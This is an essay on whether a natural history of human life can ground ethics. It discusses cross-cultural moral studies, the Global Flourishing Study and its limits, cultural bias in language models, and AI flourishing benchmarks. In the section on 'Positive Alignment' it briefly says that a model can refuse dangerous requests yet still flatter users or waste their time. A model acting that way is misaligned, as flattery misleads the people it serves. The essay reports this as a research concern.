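An observer could find evidence for Thompson's view in adoption. A child born to Finnish parents but raised from birth by an Irish family speaks as that family does and will usually pick up much of its sense of right and wrong. This is good evidence of a shared capacity, and it counts against treating each people as a separate species.

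The comparison with languages is less helpful when moral codes conflict. Finnish does not contradict Irish, and one person can speak both. But if one people teaches that a man must avenge his murdered brother and another teaches that he must not, a man cannot obey both, and it makes sense to ask which is right. Thompson leaves some room for this question. He suggests that a human language in which nobody could say "I" might be a defective human language, though he does not know whether it is. If the human life form can set a standard for languages, it might set one for moral codes too.

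### Rival answers to the same question

In *Non-Relative Virtues*, Nussbaum (1987) offers a way to compare the codes. She finds in Aristotle a list of spheres of life in which more or less every human being has to make choices. For example, everyone faces danger, has bodily appetites, and lives among people who want a share of scarce goods. Each sphere has a virtue, which Nussbaum first defines only as a disposition to choose well there. Courage is choosing well about danger, moderation is choosing well about appetite, and justice is choosing well about shared goods. Different cultures then give rival accounts of what choosing well involves.

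Her essay opens with a passage in which Aristotle calls some old customs extremely stupid. In the city of Cyme, a man on trial for murder was judged guilty if his accuser could produce enough witnesses from the accuser's own family. Aristotle could criticise this law because it was meant to find out who had killed someone and did so badly. A Martian could have pointed out that it allowed anyone with enough relatives to testify for him to convict an innocent man.

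Courage is a good test because peoples have honoured very different forms of it. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, quote an account of the Maasai of East Africa, whose ideal warrior was ready to sacrifice himself in battle out of loyalty. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, quote the anthropologist Richard Lee on the !Kung San of southern Africa, who attached no value to fighting and whose heroes were healers. They had no duels or contests of strength in which a man could prove himself, and a violent-tempered man was a misfit.

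On Nussbaum's view, both peoples were answering the question of how to act well in the face of danger. This is plausible, because !Kung healers helped the sick by entering a trance that they described as painful and frightening. The two answers may also suit different circumstances. The Maasai had herds that raiders could drive off, whereas the !Kung owned little worth stealing and could end a quarrel by moving camp. If these circumstances explain the whole difference, the two peoples do not disagree, any more than the two broods of caterpillars do.

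Suppose a man walks away from an insult that he could safely have avenged. If a Maasai warrior would call him a coward and a !Kung hunter would call him sensible, Nussbaum's scheme explains how they can be disagreeing about the same thing, but not which of them is right. Thrasymachus could accept her whole list of spheres and still say that choosing well about shared goods means taking as much as one can.

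Nussbaum also considers the objection that culture shapes the spheres themselves. On this view, a warrior who expects paradise does not face the same death as one who expects nothing. She grants that people always experience danger or hunger through some interpretation, but thinks that human lives overlap enough for people to argue about them. The overlap seems large for danger, since spears and fevers kill people whatever they believe.

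### What sixty societies praise

Curry and his colleagues looked for moral rules that all peoples share. Their theory is that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used game theory to identify seven kinds of behaviour that they predicted every society would praise. They tested this prediction on 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' writings. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained anthropologist had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

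They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant and agreed with 87 per cent of their decisions before they discussed the rest. Of the final 962 judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Pacific islands of Chuuk, where one source reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk presented respect for property as good.

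Alfano, Curry and their colleagues used a computer to extend the work to 256 societies. They listed words for each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and counted how often the words occurred in 9,653 paragraphs. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each behaviour.

| Behaviour | 60 societies, human readers | Same 60, word count | 196 others, word count |
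|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90 | 85 | 76 |
| Helping family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Respecting superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Bravery (with generosity in the word counts) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Dividing disputed goods | 15 | 58 | 43 |

The word count is a much weaker measure. Human readers had found moral judgments about helping family in 138 of the paragraphs from the original sample. The program picked out 110 of these, along with 469 others that contained no such judgments. It also gives the same score to a paragraph that praises helping one's family and one that condemns it. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably exaggerates by about as much in the other 196 societies, so the true figures there should resemble those for the first 60. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the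 larger study an extension of the smaller one rather than an independent check on it. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* (Malik, Youk and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a successor to the word lists, built from passages that members of the public annotated.

The smaller study has its own weakness. Its instructions told readers to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which must have helped produce 961 favourable judgments out of 962. Still, the readers also looked for disapproval, and it is striking that they found almost none.

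### Norms, opinions and the critics

Both studies are about norms in the anthropologist's sense, meaning what a society expects of its members. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) measured individual opinions instead. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, they collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They found the same general pattern of preferences in every country, but its strength varied considerably. These answers to invented cases need not match what the respondents' neighbours would enforce. The archive, by contrast, does not measure individual opinion, so a Maasai who privately thought warriors foolish would probably not appear in it. It also cannot show how the norms of the old differed from those of the young.

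Replying to Curry and colleagues in the same journal, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise about things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of corpses. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that some norms, such as the Hindu ban on killing cows, harm the people who keep them. Curry and colleagues answered that people may protect cows as family members, as symbols of the group, out of gratitude, or as signs of wealth. With so many explanations available, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. But an observer who wants to know whether human beings share some norms does not need the theory to cover all of them.

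The philosopher David Wong objects, more importantly, that peoples may praise the same things but rank them differently. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas his later follower Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both valued family and public justice, so Curry and his colleagues would have counted both as agreeing with everyone else. They accept that they could not measure such rankings, though their impression was that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse.

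Agreement can also conceal wrongs. Nearly every society respected property, but societies differed over who could own what, and some allowed people to own other people. A slave owner and an abolitionist both condemn theft. If Andreou is right, we should expect universal praise for justice even if injustice has a function, because a cheat also wants his neighbours to be honest. The studies are good evidence that people everywhere face similar problems and value similar kinds of help. But an observer would still need some way to judge how societies respond to those problems before concluding how humans should live.

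### A life form with a history

Human beings have greatly changed some of their answers about how to live, and Williams thought that a properly historical view of human nature left little hope of basing ethics on it. In *Changing Our Nature*, Congdon (2023) replies that Williams's argument assumes the "immutability thesis", Congdon's name for the claim that whatever makes morality objective must never change. Sophocles' Antigone holds a version of this thesis when she defends burying her brother by appealing to eternal divine laws.

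Foot's theory does not require the human life form to be unchanging. A judgment about an owl's eyes depends on how owls live now, and it can be objectively true even if their ancestors lived differently. Congdon argues that the same holds for promises. If human beings changed enough, for instance by gaining the power to control each other's minds, breaking a promise might no longer be wrong, but nobody could make that so by deciding it.

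This part of the argument succeeds. Congdon also claims that people can change their life form by finding new words for it. He takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor a distinction between describing something, which leaves it as it was, and articulating it, which helps to shape it. Biologists did not alter the microbes in our bodies by naming them the "microbiome". But two friends who talk about what their friendship means may deepen it, though they can also get it wrong. Congdon thinks that terms such as "sexual harassment" are articulations. They named a wrong that women were already suffering and helped make new kinds of relationship between men and women possible.

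This may not change the life form. Thompson could say that the capacity for respect was always there and only its historical expression is new, as when a language gains a word. Congdon's view might also let slave-owning societies claim that their elaborate vocabulary of natural masters and natural slaves articulated a new form of human life. Congdon can answer that an articulation has to be faithful to what people need, and that this one misrepresented what the slaves needed. That is the right answer, but it works only if some human needs stay much the same while the vocabulary changes.

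Hacker-Wright looks for such needs in childhood. Children cannot grow into people who act for reasons unless adults care for them patiently and sometimes take risks for them, so he concludes that human beings always need certain virtues. Congdon objects that our idea of a decent upbringing is a product of history. Much of it is, but babies in any century cannot survive unless someone is patient enough to feed them.

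If Congdon is right, an outside observer's knowledge can go out of date. A Martian that left Earth in 1800 with a perfect account of marriage would need to come back to update it, and a language model trained mainly on old books would have a similar problem.

### Whose writing the observer reads

An observer who relies on written records also depends on the people who wrote them. The sources in the 60-society study run from 1704 to 2009, and half date from 1967 or earlier. Outsiders wrote most of the archive, mainly in English. The study's readers tended to find more of the seven behaviours in societies on which the archive held more paragraphs, with a correlation of 0.43. In at least one society they found only one of the seven, probably more because of gaps in the anthropologists' notes than because the people lacked the other six.

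Folklore is a useful supplement. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that trust, guilt and fairness to people in general were more prominent in the tales of societies with more trade and money. An observer who read mostly those societies' tales might therefore overestimate how prominent these themes are across all societies.

Language models have a similar bias on a much larger scale. Developers train them on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Somewhat under half of its pages are in English, the first language of about one person in twenty. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared a GPT model's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled its people's (correlation −0.70).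 In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues reported that the answers of five GPT models were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When they told the three newest models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

Developers have since replaced all these models, and the figures may be different now. Still, the effect of the instruction suggests the models had learned more about other cultures than their ordinary answers showed. An observer can correct that part of the bias by asking better questions, but that won't recover what nobody wrote down, which includes nearly everything most people who ever lived thought about courage.

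Living people can still fill some of the gaps in the archive. The anthropologist Marjorie Shostak interviewed a !Kung woman, whom she called Nisa, about her marriages, her lovers and the deaths of her children, and published the interviews in 1981. Before then, a reader could have learned that the !Kung admired healers, but not much about what a particular !Kung woman wanted from a husband.

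## What can research on flourishing show?

Shostak learned what Nisa wanted by asking her. The Global Flourishing Study, which researchers at Baylor and Harvard universities run with the polling company Gallup, is now asking more than 200,000 people how their lives are going, and it surveys the same people every year. A Martian might hope to write its natural history of human beings from the answers, as the diver wrote her natural history of jellies from her notes.

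### Twelve questions

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) defines flourishing as the extent to which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the communities and surroundings they live in. It measures this by averaging people's answers to twelve questions, two from each of six domains, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher is better.

| Domain | What Gallup asks |
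|---|---|
| Happiness | How satisfied people are with life as a whole; how happy they usually feel |
| Health | How they rate their physical health; how they rate their mental health |
| Meaning | Whether the things they do are worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose in life |
| Character | Whether they always act to promote good, even when it is difficult; whether they can always give up some happiness now for greater happiness later |
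| Relationships | Whether they are content with their friendships and relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would want |
| Financial security | How often they worry about monthly expenses; how often they worry about safety, food or housing |

The first round, mostly in 2023, covered 202,898 adults in 22 countries, counting Hong Kong. The organisers chose countries that hold much of the world's population and differ widely in culture and religion, though none is low-income. Mainland China joined later and brought the total to 207,919. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort update*, report that 62.0 per cent of these people took part in the second round and 53.6 per cent in the third. In Hong Kong only 12.9 per cent took part in the third. The people who missed the second round tended to be younger, and more of them were single, unemployed or had little schooling.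 To compensate, the researchers give extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left.

The diver examined her jellies herself, whereas Gallup records what people think of their own condition. Such self-reports are a reasonable way to find out whether someone is happy or lonely, but they are poor evidence of whether he is good, because a complacent swindler may rate himself a 10 for promoting good and a scrupulous nurse may rate herself a 6.

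### What people answered

Indonesia had the highest average in the first round, at 8.10, followed by Israel, the Philippines, Mexico and Poland. Japan had the lowest, at 5.89, below Turkey and the United Kingdom. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against reading the list as a ranking, since speakers of different languages may understand a question, or a score of 7, differently. But a habit of choosing middle numbers does not fully explain Japan's low scores, because the same pattern appears in questions with only two possible answers.

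In *The things that money can't buy* (Perfas 2026), Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, says that people in richer countries feel more financially secure and rate their lives higher overall, but score lower than people in middle-income countries on relationships, meaning and concern for others. Within a country, though, financially secure people tend to find more meaning in life. An observer who had only the national averages might conclude that a pay rise would make someone's life feel less meaningful, and would be wrong about most individuals. In the latest results, from December 2026, hope, gratitude and good relationships had positive effects around the world, and these effects were largest in the more developed countries.

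Other patterns vary by country. Married people scored higher than single people in most countries, but in India they scored 0.39 lower. Americans with an employer scored 1.50 higher than unemployed Americans, while in Kenya the difference was 0.09.

The differences by age worried the researchers most. Earlier studies, mainly of life satisfaction, had found that young and old people were better off than the middle-aged. Across the 22 countries, flourishing is now flat at about 7.0 from age 18 to 49 and then rises, reaching 7.36 among people over 80. In Poland and Tanzania it mostly falls with age. A natural historian would want to know whether rising contentment is a stage of human life, as the larval stages are part of a monarch butterfly's life. One round of answers cannot settle this, because today's young people may grow happier as they age or may belong to a generation that stays unhappy.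 If their generation is the exception, their low scores might resemble short-sightedness, a common condition with a recent cause. Gallup would have to follow them for much longer than five years to find out.

### From a correlation to a need

Suppose the Martian finds that people who are content with their friendships are also more satisfied with their lives. That is a statistic about a population. "Human beings need friends" is a natural-historical judgment, and it states an Aristotelian necessity. To get from the first to the second, the Martian needs at least four more premises:

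1. Friendship helps to produce the satisfaction.
2. Nothing that people could have instead would do the same for them.
3. This is true wherever human beings live, including places and times outside the sample.
4. What friendless people lack is part of living well as a human being.

The first premise could be false if cheerful people find it easier to make friends. Researchers can test this by following the same people over time. *Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study* lists social support, a sense of belonging and loneliness among the most prominent predictors of how well people were flourishing a year later, after adjustment for many other differences. Two of the twelve flourishing questions are about relationships, so part of this link may come from people giving similar answers twice. But each domain of flourishing also predicted the others.

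Smaller studies can help show which friendships matter. *Quality over quantity* (2026) reports that, among schoolchildren who took part in group dance, those with more mutual friends had somewhat higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.12), while their total number of friends made no clear difference (0.03). The link with mutual friends was weaker later in the study, so this evidence is tentative.

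To test the second premise, researchers need to see what happens to people who go without. In the Global Flourishing Study, adults who remembered feeling like outsiders as children scored 0.26 lower on flourishing than other adults, and those who remembered abuse scored 0.34 lower. These figures are adjusted for family finances, childhood health and several other factors. An unmeasured difference could still explain the figure for abuse, but VanderWeele and colleagues calculate that it would need a risk ratio of about 1.74 with both abuse and poor flourishing. Unhappy adults may also remember their childhoods as worse than they were.

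An experiment in Romania avoids both problems. Charles Nelson and colleagues studied 136 young children in Bucharest's orphanages, randomly assigning some to foster families and the rest to stay. In 2007 they reported that at four and a half the fostered children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those assigned to stay. Children who had always lived with their own families averaged 109. Children who moved earlier tended to recover more. Foster homes differ from orphanages in many ways besides affection, but the experiment is good evidence that small children need something families usually give them. This need fits the tests that doctors use for short-sightedness, since development stalls when it isn't met and partly recovers when it is. No one has run a similar experiment on adults and friendship, and it would be wrong to assign people to years without friends.

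Correlations can also miss a need. Everyone who answered Gallup's questions had air to breathe, so breathing correlates with nothing in the data. Correlations can also suggest needs that don't exist. Adults who remembered childhood abuse volunteered, gave and helped more than others. This doesn't show that human beings need abuse to become generous, because plenty of people become generous without it, so the second premise fails.

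The best evidence for the third premise is that people who had felt like outsiders scored lower in every country Gallup surveyed. People who had never married did not score lower in every country. But 22 countries in the 2020s are a small part of human history, and the natural history is supposed to cover all of it.

No survey can test the fourth premise. Foot discusses a patient, perhaps lobotomized, whose doctor described him as perfectly happy picking up leaves all day. He might have rated his life a 10. If a drug could make lonely people just as satisfied without friends, most of us would still think they were missing something. The Martian could record that most of us think so, but to agree, it would have to judge for itself what living well includes.

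### The letter-writers

Foot's hardest case for any measure of happiness comes from *Dying We Live*, a collection of last letters by people the Nazis executed for resisting. One of them was the farm boy who refused to join the SS. The letter-writers still cared about their lives, and many wrote that they loved their families and longed to go home.

Foot thought that these people sacrificed their happiness in one sense but not in another. They longed for something good but could no longer get it by decent means. Giving in would not have brought them the happiness they wanted, so happiness had become impossible for them whatever they chose.

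If Gallup had been surveying the boy, his record would have stopped after the first round, and Gallup would have counted him as a dropout, just like someone who had changed his telephone number. The researchers would then have given extra weight to other young men from farms who still answered, including some who had joined the SS.

If an interviewer had reached him in his cell, he would probably have given low scores for happiness and safety and high ones for purpose and relationships. The second question about character would not have suited him, because he had given up his happiness without expecting greater happiness later. A warm, well-fed recruit of the same age might have convinced himself that he always promoted good. An honest 0 on that question instead of a 10 would have lowered his average across the twelve questions by only 0.83 points, and he could have made that up by scoring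 five points higher on each of the two happiness questions.

A different index could give more weight to character, or ask other people to judge it. A researcher could also interview men who gave in, decades afterwards. If most of them were ashamed, this would be evidence that they had not got what they hoped for. But some would be content, and Foot would not think this refuted her. Critics may object that nothing could then refute her, and they would be partly right, since she was not predicting how people would feel. Yet some interviews would make her view harder to believe. If many men who had hated what the SS did, but joined it to save themselves, remembered clearly what they had done there and still said that they had got back everything they wanted, Foot would have to explain what they were missing.

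The Human Flourishing Program is preparing in-depth interviews in which study participants will describe their lives in their own words. These should be closer to field notes and to the letters than twelve numbers are. In Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public*, VanderWeele says that the question is "no longer whether flourishing can be measured". He and his colleagues are more careful in their 2025 paper, where they accept that any assessment will capture only some aspects of flourishing. The letters show why this caution is right, since someone who reads the boy's letter can learn what he refused to count as happiness.

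### Who chose the domains?

Choosing six domains involves a view about what is good for people. In *Who gets to define flourishing?*, Willen, Williamson and Walsh (2025) make this objection to VanderWeele's programme at Harvard. They argue that theological commitments have shaped its measures and so will influence its findings and the policies it recommends.

The finding about religion is the most open to this suspicion. People who attended services more than once a week averaged 7.67, and those who never attended averaged 6.86. None of the twelve questions mentions religion, and the researchers also reported that people who attended services had slightly more pain and suffering, so they probably weren't hiding unwelcome results. But a believer may find it easier than an equally thoughtful doubter to say that she understands her purpose in life, so the gap might be smaller on an index that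 a doubter had designed.

VanderWeele agrees that data cannot define the good. In *Empirical Science Can't Define Flourishing—But It Has a Role*, he gives science the more modest job of helping to fill in what a definition means for actual human lives. In *How Can We Learn About Human Flourishing from Research?* (2022), he adds that researchers should also draw on philosophy, theology and history. Foot could accept this division of labour. The diver did something similar when she decided to include a jelly's tentacles in her notes but not the sand stuck to them.

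The diver could find out that she had recorded the wrong things, and the study also allows some correction, because its data are open and critics can calculate their own index. Without the two questions about money, Brazil rises from fifteenth place to ninth and Sweden falls from thirteenth to eighteenth, while Japan stays last. Gallup has also asked participants how much they value the various domains. If people in every country valued them, that would resemble the agreement about moral rules that anthropologists have recorded. But Thrasymachus could replace the questions about character with questions about power, and the data would not show which index better measured living well.

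### Flourishing as a test for AI

People who build AI systems have begun to use these domains as a standard. In 2025 Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a set of 1,229 questions for language models, on behalf of Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other religious groups. Its seven dimensions are close to VanderWeele's six domains with faith and spirituality added. The researchers multiply the seven scores and take the seventh root, so one low score lowers the total more than it would lower an average. For example, a model with six scores of 90 and one of 30 gets 77, while the average would be 81. The best of the 28 models they tested, all since replaced, scored 72 out of 100.

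Gloo's team chose this standard, and language models judged the answers to questions that had no single correct answer. An atheist might ask why faith should count as much as health. The benchmark can show that a model's advice about debt or grief resembles what Gloo's team thinks is good advice. A more basic problem is that nobody acted on the advice, so the results can't show whether it helped anyone.

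*Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026), a review in the journal *Information*, proposes that developers and universities run randomised trials to measure people's flourishing with and without a particular AI product. Users would rate their own lives on VanderWeele's six domains of flourishing. The review does not score any models. It uses argument and earlier research to sort products into those that mostly help, such as tools for statistics, those that mostly harm, and those that help only up to a point.

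The two authors put companion chatbots in the harmful group and think companies should stop developing most or all of them. They cite a study in which 33 per cent of American teenagers said they used such companions for social interaction and relationships. They base their view on the natural-historical judgment that "for humans to flourish, we need each other", and that we need to meet face to face. There is good evidence that we need each other, but the claim that we need to meet face to face is stronger, and a year of data on loneliness doesn't show whether a telephone call or a chatbot could do part of what a visit does. Trials could test that if they lasted long enough for users to lose touch with their friends.

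Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want flourishing to guide how developers train AI systems as well as how they test them. Alignment is the effort to make such systems act as people intend. The authors, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think most of this work has concentrated on preventing harm. A model can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or waste their time. They compare alignment work to psychology when psychologists studied mental illness and neglected what makes a life go well.

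The paper cites the Global Flourishing Study as evidence that some conditions of a good life are widely shared and others depend on context. But it argues against imposing the study's domains on anyone, because a company that trained a model to promote one ideal could end up manipulating people for their own good. Users and communities would therefore choose the standard. One person might want a model that just follows instructions, and another might want one that holds her to her long-term goals. Many separate bodies would share oversight. The paper is a research proposal, so there are no scores or judges yet.

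This protects people from a company with a narrow idea of the good life, but it does less for someone whose own idea is bad. Laukkonen and colleagues deny that they are relativists who would satisfy every preference, appropriate or not, but they say more about who should decide than about what would make a decision appropriate. If the farm boy had asked such a system whether to join the SS, and told it that he cared above all about his conscience, it could have helped him to refuse. But if the recruit had told it that he cared above all about getting home to his parents, it would have needed some reason beyond his stated goals to tell him that joining was not the way to do it.
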